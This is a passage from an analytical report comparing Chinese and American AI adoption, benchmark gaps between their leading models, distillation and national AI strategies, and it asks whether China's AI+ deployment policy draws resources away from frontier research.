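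American use is often shallow too. Only 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The survey didn't include China, so it can't show whether Chinese or American firms use AI more deeply.

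### Is AI+ causing the growth?

AI+ can't explain most of the growth in AI use so far. Daily token use in China rose a thousandfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the State Council's detailed AI+ plan was in force for only the last four months of that period. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths in 11 months without a national target. Better models and lower prices would have increased use in both countries. DeepSeek, for example, cut the price of its V4-Pro model by three-quarters.

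Policy may still have added to the growth. China's industry ministry has issued a notice aimed at making computing power cheaper for small businesses, and the three big state-owned telecoms companies now sell tokens in monthly packages. One Beijing customer told Xinhua that he pays China Mobile about 60 yuan ($9) a month for an AI agent and 50 million tokens. The telecoms companies are responding to commercial demand as well as official priorities, and nobody knows how much they would have done without AI+.

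#### The case that AI+ will fall short

Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expected AI+ to disappoint because China lacked private money to pay for it. The earlier Internet+ campaign began in 2015, when China was creating an average of 238 venture funds a year. By the second quarter of 2025, venture funding had fallen to $4.7 billion, its lowest level in a decade. Internet+ also spread products that already worked, such as mobile payments and food delivery apps, whereas AI needs further development before it works reliably in a particular hospital or factory. Singer thinks most projects will stall without investors willing to wait years.

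The revival of AI investment in 2026 doesn't fully answer Singer's argument, because much of the money went to a few model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, while his argument is about the companies that fit AI to particular workplaces. But he also interprets the goal as AI across 90% of large parts of the economy, a higher standard than the State Council's target for devices and agents.

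Sheehan's pessimistic case rests more on the difficulty of adopting AI. Under Internet+, a nail salon needed only to join a platform such as WeChat to take orders and payments. To benefit much from AI, a company may have to reorganise how it works, which requires skilled staff or help from a specialised start-up. The party can most easily mobilise state-owned companies, but they are not known for technical talent or adapting quickly.

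Better models could weaken this argument. A coding agent can now write much of the software that connects a model to a company's records, which used to take a team of engineers. But it can't get a regulator's approval or persuade nurses to change how they record symptoms.

#### Permission and data

Sheehan also makes an optimistic case, in which AI+ works without much new money. Officials are somewhat freer to experiment under a State Council policy because they are less likely to be punished if a trial fails, which he calls "policy as permission". This permission could help most in rich cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen, which can still afford trials and have many of the companies that would run them. If those trials made money, private firms elsewhere could copy them.

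The plan could also make more data available. The State Council wants copyright rules that suit AI development, and wants to open up publicly funded copyrighted work, which includes most academic research. Sheehan thinks this could encourage judges to give developers more freedom to train on copyrighted material. The National Data Administration, which exists to get more economic value out of data, could also create and share public datasets.

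China has made some progress on data since he wrote. By August 2026 it had more than 126,000 official "high-quality" datasets, and their total volume had grown by over 89% since March, according to *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (陈, 2026). These figures have the same weakness as the uptake targets, since an official can get credit for a dataset that no developer opens. But useful data would help frontier labs as well as hospitals and factories, so this part of a deployment policy could support research instead of taking resources from it.

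Sheehan leans towards the pessimistic case. He expects a plan like this to have most of its effect within about two years, or by the second half of 2027. He thinks China may well spread AI successfully over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but because of economic recovery, easier technology and determined entrepreneurs rather than the plan. If he is right, even rapid Chinese diffusion would be weak evidence that policy had diverted resources from AGI research.

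### Jobs as a political limit

The Chinese government wants companies to use AI but also to keep people employed. In 2025 a Chinese court ruled for a worker named Liu, whose Beijing employer had replaced him with an automated system. The court held that replacement by AI is not a valid reason for dismissal, and that an employer must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another job. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Beijing's labour bureau published the decision as a "model case" for similar disputes.

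Scanlon, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that such protections may slow AI adoption. The party fears protests, and its legitimacy depends partly on rising living standards. In 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against Baidu's robotaxis, and the authorities then stopped approving new vehicles and expansion into other cities for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that the food delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers.

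Youth unemployment makes officials more cautious. It reached 18.9% in August 2025, fell to 16.9% by March 2026 and was back at about 19% in August 2026, according to VandeHei. Scanlon acknowledges that weak hiring and the property slump contribute to these figures, so they don't show that AI is already destroying jobs. But officials may worry that AI will make unemployment worse. In AI+, the State Council called for assessments of the risk to employment, and in January 2026 the labour ministry announced plans for a policy on AI and jobs. These steps are hard to reconcile with VandeHei's claim that China isn't much concerned about white-collar job losses.

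Singer adds in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the danger grows if AI+ succeeds. Students who choose a degree at 18 may find that their field has changed completely by the time they graduate at 22. Graduates who did everything the system required and still can't find work would be a political problem as well as an economic one.

These are good reasons to doubt that China can deploy AI without regard to public opinion, but the evidence that job protection has slowed adoption overall is weak. The robotaxi freeze was temporary, and the account of Meituan comes from one unnamed person. The court limited dismissals but not the use of AI, so a company can comply by giving AI to its existing staff or by not replacing people who leave. Not replacing them would protect Liu but reduce openings for young people looking for his kind of job.

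### Consumers, offices and factories

Neither country has a clear lead among consumers. Slightly more than half of all Chinese people used generative AI by June 2026. In the United States, about half of respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey used it outside work in November 2025. Comparing these figures understates China's relative use because the Chinese figure covers the whole population, including small children, while the American survey covers working-age adults. But the American figure is seven months older and had been rising by about ten percentage points a year.

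The United States is probably ahead in office use of AI. By November 2025, more than 60% of American workers in finance and in professional services, such as law and accounting, used generative AI at work. The available Chinese figures show that use of AI office apps more than doubled in a year, but not what share of workers use them. But in January 2026, Lin Junyang and Yao Shunyu both described weaker business demand in China. The rise in token use since then suggests that the gap may be narrowing.

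China accounted for more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to VandeHei. But many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use little or no AI, so the number of robots is a better measure of automation than of AI.

China may also lead in the use of AI in factories, but the figures are harder to compare. China's industry ministry says that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan ($2.9 million) use AI. Allen's figures imply a rate of about 12% for American manufacturers at the end of 2025, but that rate includes very small firms, which use AI less. The ministry also counts more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories, 9,000 "advanced" ones, some 500 "excellent" ones and 15 at the highest level. Fewer than 1% of these factories have reached the top two levels, so most are still at an early stage, even though manufacturing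 is where China is strongest.

Factories probably compete less with frontier labs for computing power than other AI users do. A camera system that checks parts for scratches can run on a small model, and a lab would gain little from the chips that system uses. Coding agents and popular chatbots use far more of a lab's computing power, and American labs, like Chinese ones, have to provide them.

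## The gap between the best Chinese and American models

If AI+ had deprived frontier research of resources, Chinese models should have fallen further behind American ones since August 2025, when the State Council set out the policy in detail. The gap seems to have widened in late 2025 but narrowed by mid-2026, and since October its size has depended heavily on which test is used.

### What the main measures count

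Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating, not a difference in the percentage of questions answered correctly. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 trailed the leader by only 5 points.

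The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in test scores, while the 2.7% is based on Arena ratings, so together they don't show a trend. But Stanford HAI finds that the American lead on Arena was substantial in 2023 and had shrunk considerably by early 2025.

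Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to match American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek's model scored 800, which means that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, because the Commerce Department also restricts chip sales to China,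 but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages scores on coding, science, office work and general knowledge. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the best Chinese models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 in April. The company replaced or revised many of the tests in October, and the gap became much larger (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

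| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI: votes on Arena | February 2025 | 5 points (0.4%) |
| Stanford HAI: votes on Arena | March 2026 | 39 points (2.7%) |
| Epoch AI: Capabilities Index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI: government tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Artificial Analysis: index version 4 | April 2026 | 6 points |
| Artificial Analysis: last scores on version 4 | October 2026 | 3 points |
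| Artificial Analysis: index version 5 | October 2026 | 12 points |

### Why 3% and half a year can describe the same models

A percentage difference between two Arena ratings means little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, its predictions of which model would win each vote wouldn't change, but the 2.7% gap would fall to 1.6%. The expected share of votes is a more useful measure. Under the standard chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

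Voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini at about the same rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI. On the Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-5 mini about 144, a difference of 4%. By Epoch AI's calculation, the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on that index, so 6 points is about five months of progress. A 4% difference in scores, a 56 to 44 split in votes and five months of progress can therefore all describe the same gap.

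Someone asking for a recipe may hardly notice a difference of that size, but it matters more in a long programming task, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### Tang Jie's warning and later releases

At AGI-Next in January 2026, Zhipu's Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States might be "actually widening". At the same event, Alibaba's Lin Junyang put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

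Epoch AI's Capabilities Index supports Tang's view that the gap is widening, although The Decoder thought recent open-source releases suggested the opposite. The best American score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 154 in November. Four leading Chinese models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, released between July and December, all scored about 145. The gap therefore grew from about 5 points to about 9, although each score is uncertain by several points.

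These were also the first months of AI+, but the policy had probably not had time to weaken those models by drawing resources away from research. Labs would have done much of the research behind them before officials could act on the plan.

The gap then seemed to close. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, which came third on the Artificial Analysis index. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought it had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier estimate of six to nine that was itself debated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted only 12 wins for Kimi K3 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had chosen to publish, so the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) went too far.

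Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the American lead at 9% in May and 6% in June (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The firm put it at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

#### The effect of changing the tests

In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the old version of the Artificial Analysis index, 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*). Within days, Artificial Analysis published scores on the new version. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra at 57, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had supposedly brought China within 3% of the frontier, scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 (杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence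 Index v5 基准上线*).

The new index relies mostly on private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. The gap may therefore have looked smaller before partly because some models' training data included the public tests or similar ones. But Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long tasks for AI agents, and American models may be better at those. The overall scores can't separate the two explanations.

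Results from one of the new private tests suggest that unfamiliar questions don't fully explain the gap. In FrontierCode 2.0, models have to change real software well enough that its maintainers would accept the result. 杨 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

CAISI had found a similar split in the spring. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. It scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public test of fixing software bugs, but only 44% to 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language.

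### What can hide a widening gap

Easy tests make models look closer than they are. On one set of competition mathematics problems that CAISI used, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score can't rise further, so a weaker model's score can catch up even if the stronger model is improving faster, a problem researchers call saturation. Faulty questions also make scores less reliable, and Stanford HAI cites a review that judged up to 42% of the questions in a widely used test invalid.

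Comparisons of released models also leave out models that labs have not released. A forum comment from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, points out that Anthropic was already using its stronger Mythos model internally in February 2026. Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 in April within weeks of finishing it. Judging by release dates, the two countries looked less than two months apart, but the commenter put the true gap at about six months. This is a rough guess, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

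Measuring the lag in months can also hide a widening gap. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind closed ones but 8 points lower on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gain should take about seven months, so the frontier must have been moving faster than that. If it keeps speeding up, a steady four-month lag will mean a growing difference in ability.

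### Training on American models' answers

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Chinese documents also contain evidence of distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

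Distillation needs relatively little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to other models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. After learning from R1, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, close to R1's own 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9%, so small models gain less of R1's ability.

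Distillation mainly helps a lab catch up, and a lab that relies on it alone will struggle to take the lead. Epoch AI notes that models usually also need large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and that distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in general use. American labs can also prevent distillation of their best models by keeping them private.

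*6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim expects the gap would be bigger without distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. This division matters for judging AI+ because if the policy had reduced homegrown research while labs learned more from Claude and GPT, the overall gap might not have changed.

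### Original work by Chinese labs

Chinese labs produce their own methods, which is a better sign of homegrown research. Many of these methods save computing power.

DeepSeek's GRPO method reduced the computation needed to train models to reason. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest of the group, so there is no need for the second model that other methods used to judge each attempt. DeepSeek has also developed a form of sparse attention. Normally a model compares each new word with everything earlier in the text, which takes a great deal of computation in a long document. With sparse attention, it first picks out the passages most likely to matter and does the full comparison only with those.

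Low-precision training saves memory. A model's parameters are numbers, often stored in 16 bits each, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, it would take up about 500. Moonshot released its trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 mostly in 4-bit form, and it takes up about 595 gigabytes, according to Artificial Analysis. It fits in the memory of eight H100s, while a 16-bit version would need 25.

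Four bits allow only 16 different values, so every parameter has to be rounded. Rounding a model after training can damage it. Moonshot instead trained its model with rounded parameters during the last stage of training, while keeping a precise copy of each one. Suppose the rounded values go up in steps of 0.25 and a parameter's precise value is 0.60, which rounds to 0.50. Training then raises the parameter by 0.01 three times. If the computer kept only the rounded value, each increase would be lost. In the precise copy, the increases bring the value to 0.63, which rounds to 0.75. The model can therefore keep learning from small corrections while adapting to rounded values.

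Labs outside China also worked on sparse attention and low-precision arithmetic, and they made the largest breakthroughs of the past decade. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with the transformer (the design behind nearly all of today's language models), the laws that predict how models improve with size, and the first reasoning models. Interconnects considers even Kimi K3 mostly the result of scaling up known methods well.

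The shortage of chips at Chinese labs seems to have pushed Chinese research towards efficiency without stopping it. Moonshot released its 4-bit models after the State Council published AI+.

### The use of Chinese models abroad

Foreign developers use Chinese models heavily, partly because many are open-weight and cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens in the 30 days to 7 October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was the most used model there, according to the state newspaper China Daily, and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. Xiaomi, best known for phones, accounted for almost a fifth of OpenRouter's volume within a year of releasing its first models (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

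OpenRouter's figures overstate China's share of the world market because, as Epoch AI points out, most people who use Claude, for instance, don't go through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is also small. DeepSeek's 85 trillion tokens there come to less than 3 trillion a day, whereas models in China were already processing more than 500 trillion a day in June. But the growth is probably real. CAISI, which has no reason to favor DeepSeek, found in an earlier evaluation that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models.

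Deployment through downloadable models need not compete with research for chips. When a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own servers, the lab that made it uses no computing power to serve that company. The lab also earns nothing directly, though it may win paying customers and a reputation that helps it raise money. A strong open model can therefore both improve a lab's research standing and spread its technology abroad.

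Popularity is still a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. OpenRouter's most used model scored 32 on the new index, far below the leaders. Chinese models near the frontier are also no longer very cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of a typical task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the gap can show about AI+

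Even a stable gap wouldn't prove that deployment had taken nothing from research. If Chinese labs were seven months behind before AI+ and still are, they might have cut the lag to four months without the policy. Distillation makes any such loss harder to detect because it ties Chinese progress to American progress.

A widening gap wouldn't prove crowding out either, because a shortage of chips could cause it alone. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose a lab is four months behind on the day it releases a model, and the frontier moves at a steady pace. If the lab releases a model every six months, its lag grows to ten months before the next one appears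 and averages seven. Releasing every 12 months would let the lag reach 16 months and raise the average to ten, even if the lab moved no chips from research to customers.

Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November 2026 but may not appear until 2027 because of American limits on computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American labs have also been cracking down on distillation since September. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, these restrictions will be more obvious explanations than China's deployment policy, which will have been in force for over a year.

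Comparing Chinese labs with one another is a somewhat better test. If serving the state's deployment goals held back research, Zhipu, which focuses on state customers, should have fallen behind DeepSeek, which treats products as secondary. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 32 on the new index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher, and Moonshot had far better access to Nvidia chips abroad than most of its rivals. The ranking fits differences in chip access better than differences in customers, though three models are too few to settle the matter and DeepSeek's was built partly for low cost.

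## How American strategy weighs the frontier against deployment

AGI research could take chips, money and engineers away from deployment in the United States, just as deployment could take them away from AGI research in China. Several prominent Americans think this is happening and want their country to act more like China. Testing their claim, like the one about China, means asking a counterfactual question, in this case whether Americans would use AI more, or use it better, if nobody in the United States were trying to build AGI. For most uses, they probably wouldn't. AGI is mainly the goal of a few companies, which also sell AI to millions of customers, and the federal government has mostly promoted building, selling and using AI.

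### What federal policy promotes

The White House published its main AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, in July 2025, a month before the State Council published AI+. The plan's language was grander than that of AI+, and CSIS quotes a passage about an "industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" arriving together.

The plan's measures were more ordinary. The White House said slow adoption by large, established organisations was a bottleneck, and proposed test sites where companies could try AI under looser rules. It wanted government agencies and the armed forces to use more AI, and American firms to export whole packages of chips, models and applications to allies. It also supported frontier research, including work on how models function and how to control them, but set no goal of building AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan welcomes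 the plan's support for open models, which companies can adapt and run themselves.

Later programmes have been similar. Under the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, the Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data to build AI for research. China's State Council likewise wants large models for science. The US government has also introduced standards for AI agents, in an effort led by CAISI. Chan expects the standards to make agents more secure and easier to develop.

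Washington has weaker tools for spreading AI than Beijing does. According to American Affairs, the United States has no national computing vouchers for start-ups and no cross-sector deployment mandate like China's AI+. Unlike Chinese provinces, American states don't automatically compete to carry out national priorities. The closest equivalent is a contest for regional innovation grants, but Congress spread the money thinly to please many constituencies. Beijing also requires developers to register algorithms while subsidising data centres and power lines, whereas Washington mostly leaves software alone but has permit rules that slow construction.

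Federal interest in AGI has varied. The Wire China cites reports that the Biden administration imposed export controls partly because it wanted to reach AGI before China. In 2025 the Trump administration put more weight on keeping the world dependent on American chips, cloud services and models. That policy would spread American technology, though many of the users would be foreign.

#### "Super intelligence" as an official term

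On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an "Era of Super Intelligence". From the new term alone, the government might seem to have adopted a goal more ambitious than AGI.

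However, the order mainly changes a name, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may now concern ordinary software, such as a program that sorts mail. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean either AGI or a general-purpose model. A legal definition could help, and *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft one.

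On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others signed a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). This approach matters more than the new name because a government that leaves frontier research to companies lets them pursue AGI without making it a national programme.

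### What the companies' spending buys

Several American companies want to build AGI. Jordan Schneider, founder of ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the West believe they are creating the future they read about in science fiction as children. The goal is also useful in lobbying. The Wire China points out that companies invoke a race with China when they ask for more power plants, fewer state rules and access to copyrighted material.

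Chan put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The later estimate of up to $828 billion also includes SpaceX. Chan describes this spending as a bet on AGI and cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

Most American AI computing power is used for something other than research at the leading labs. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the five leading labs used about 6 million at most. OpenAI used about half of its share for research. If the other four did the same, research at all five labs used about a fifth of the country's AI compute. The rest went to answering users, running recommendation systems or serving cloud customers, who may have been doing their own research.

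A fifth is still a lot when chips are scarce, because a chip running an experiment can't serve customers at the same time. Over several years, though, the hope of AGI has probably increased the number of chips available for both uses. CSIS notes that American capital markets valued OpenAI very highly despite its limited revenue. Investors would presumably have funded fewer data centres if they had expected only a better search engine.

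This also makes American deployment vulnerable. If investors lose faith in AGI, they may stop funding data centres that also serve customers. CSIS warns that if overvalued AI companies fall in value, the effects could spread through the economy.

#### Signs of crowding out elsewhere

Chan also worries more broadly that data centres crowd out other economic activity by raising energy prices and absorbing investment. CSIS reports that without data centre equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. That figure comes from subtracting one part of growth from the total, so it can't show what would have happened without the boom. Investors might have put the money into factories, or they might have spent much less and left the economy weaker.

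The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao makes a criticism closer to Ding's theory. In an article that ChinaTechNews summarises, Jiang argues that America's AI spending has raised productivity among data centre operators and software developers but hardly at all in other industries. This is a weakness if it lasts. But Ding's historical cases suggest that broad gains take decades, so their absence in 2026 doesn't show that AGI research is delaying them.

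### The case for copying China's emphasis

American calls to put diffusion first predate AI+. In 2023, ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, written with Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, argued that neither better chips nor better algorithms would give the West a lasting lead, so policymakers should turn from research to adoption. It recommended mapping all the rules that apply to AI, so that companies would know what they could do, and giving education more attention.

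ChinaTalk thought China might be only a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's, but Huawei is still far behind. Its forecast about algorithms has held up better, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier.

More people made similar arguments after AI+. Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu think AGI has distracted American companies from useful products. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare, want the United States to redirect its talent towards practical applications with measurable results. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China builds AI into its industries.

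In March 2025, Schmidt and two co-authors opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superhuman AI, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They feared that China would retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, rather than let one rival control such a technology. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would be extremely powerful, so it does not imply doubt about AGI. It also does not depend on any view about the value of deploying AI in chatbots and factories.

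#### Graylin's argument

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building businesses in China, argues more broadly in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no finish line after which the winner stays ahead permanently. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and software is easier to copy than fissile material. If everyone soon has good models, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best, as in Ding's theory.

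Some of his evidence was weak when he wrote, and some is now out of date. In spring 2026 he put the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, when CAISI's estimate was about eight months. He also relied on remarks suggesting that China had bought no H200 chips, but Nvidia has since sold licensed chips of that generation there. His broader argument doesn't depend on either claim, but it would fail if AI sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few months became a large difference in ability.

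Graylin also describes the competition as a *stag hunt*, from game theory. Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds both for a month. Either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares by deploying AI. He wants both countries to concentrate on deployment now and pursue superintelligence together later.

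The comparison is flawed because a hunter in the game can't catch a stag alone, whereas building superintelligence doesn't inherently require two countries. If an American company succeeded alone, it would still get the reward. Cooperation is more clearly necessary for keeping such a system safe, because one country's precautions don't protect it from the other country's mistakes.

### Several races at once

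Chan thinks the two countries are running partly different races. He writes that Chinese companies are also rushing to build first-rate general models, but that they compete harder in three other ways:

- **Efficiency:** they try to get more from limited chips and memory, for instance by storing a model's parameters in fewer bits.
- **Adoption:** they release open models that developers around the world can download. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads.
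- **Physical integration:** they put AI into cars, glasses, robots and phones. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat.

This account fits the evidence better than the idea of a single race. It explains how China can lead in humanoid robot production while its best models trail. It also allows for American strengths such as self-driving cars, where Chan counts Waymo and Tesla among the world leaders.

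Chan calls the Chinese approach "a fundamentally different bet", but his own explanation makes it sound less like a choice. He says necessity partly drives it, because export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. A company that uses chips sparingly because it can't buy more hasn't bet against large clusters. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, for example, wants far more compute than he has. Policy explains more of the interest in factories and robots, where Beijing has set goals and local governments have put in money.

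American Affairs makes the related complaint that Americans judge the contest by their own measures, such as benchmark scores and data centre size. China became a serious competitor in other industries by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and it could do so again. The article also argues that Beijing hasn't settled on one route for AI and is supporting several.

### Replies to the critics

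One reply is that better models spread faster because they can do more. Suppose an office task has 20 independent steps. An AI agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task without error only 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time. An accountant might well pay for the second agent but would have little use for the first. Frontier research that raises per-step reliability by a few points can therefore do more for adoption than a subsidy.

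The reply holds up better for long tasks such as programming than for everyday chat, where a more intelligent model often doesn't attract more daily users, as Tencent's Yao Shunyu observed. By Graylin's account, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot passed 100 million daily users even though its model wasn't the world's most capable.

Customer revenue also pays for research, as it has at Anthropic. An American lab that gave up AGI research to serve customers might soon have worse products and fewer customers.

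It is unclear whether the United States is behind in AI adoption. It probably leads in office use, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market, according to CSIS. A 2024 survey cited by CSIS found that 83% of Chinese organisations and 65% of American ones used generative AI, but a slightly larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it.

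American companies can also use Chinese models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the programming company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The United States can therefore get cheap, good enough models without its own frontier labs having to make them. CSIS adds that this complicates comparisons, because some of America's success in adoption depends on Chinese research.

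The critics' best examples are often obstacles unrelated to AGI. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for secret work, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. Faster testing would fix that without taking researchers from frontier labs. Most of the critics' other proposals, such as Chan's grants and subsidised compute for open models, could also be adopted without requiring labs to give up AGI. Subsidised compute could leave the labs with fewer chips, but the effect would be small unless the programme were very large.

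### How readings of China become policy arguments

The dispute about China's priorities matters in Washington because people use it to argue for cooperation, speed or export controls. Their conclusions often depend on more than how they interpret China's priorities.

#### Room for cooperation

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the United States has more room to cooperate with China than most people think, because China is not racing towards AGI. They point to signs of Chinese interest in safety: in February 2025 leading Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed international work to prevent serious risks.

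Evidence that DeepSeek and other labs want AGI has since weakened the claim that China isn't racing, at least as it applies to companies. The case for cooperation can still hold, because rivals have more to gain from an agreement when both are close to a dangerous technology than when only one is interested, although they may also find it harder to trust each other. The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion also supports the case by showing that some people close to the leadership share the worry.

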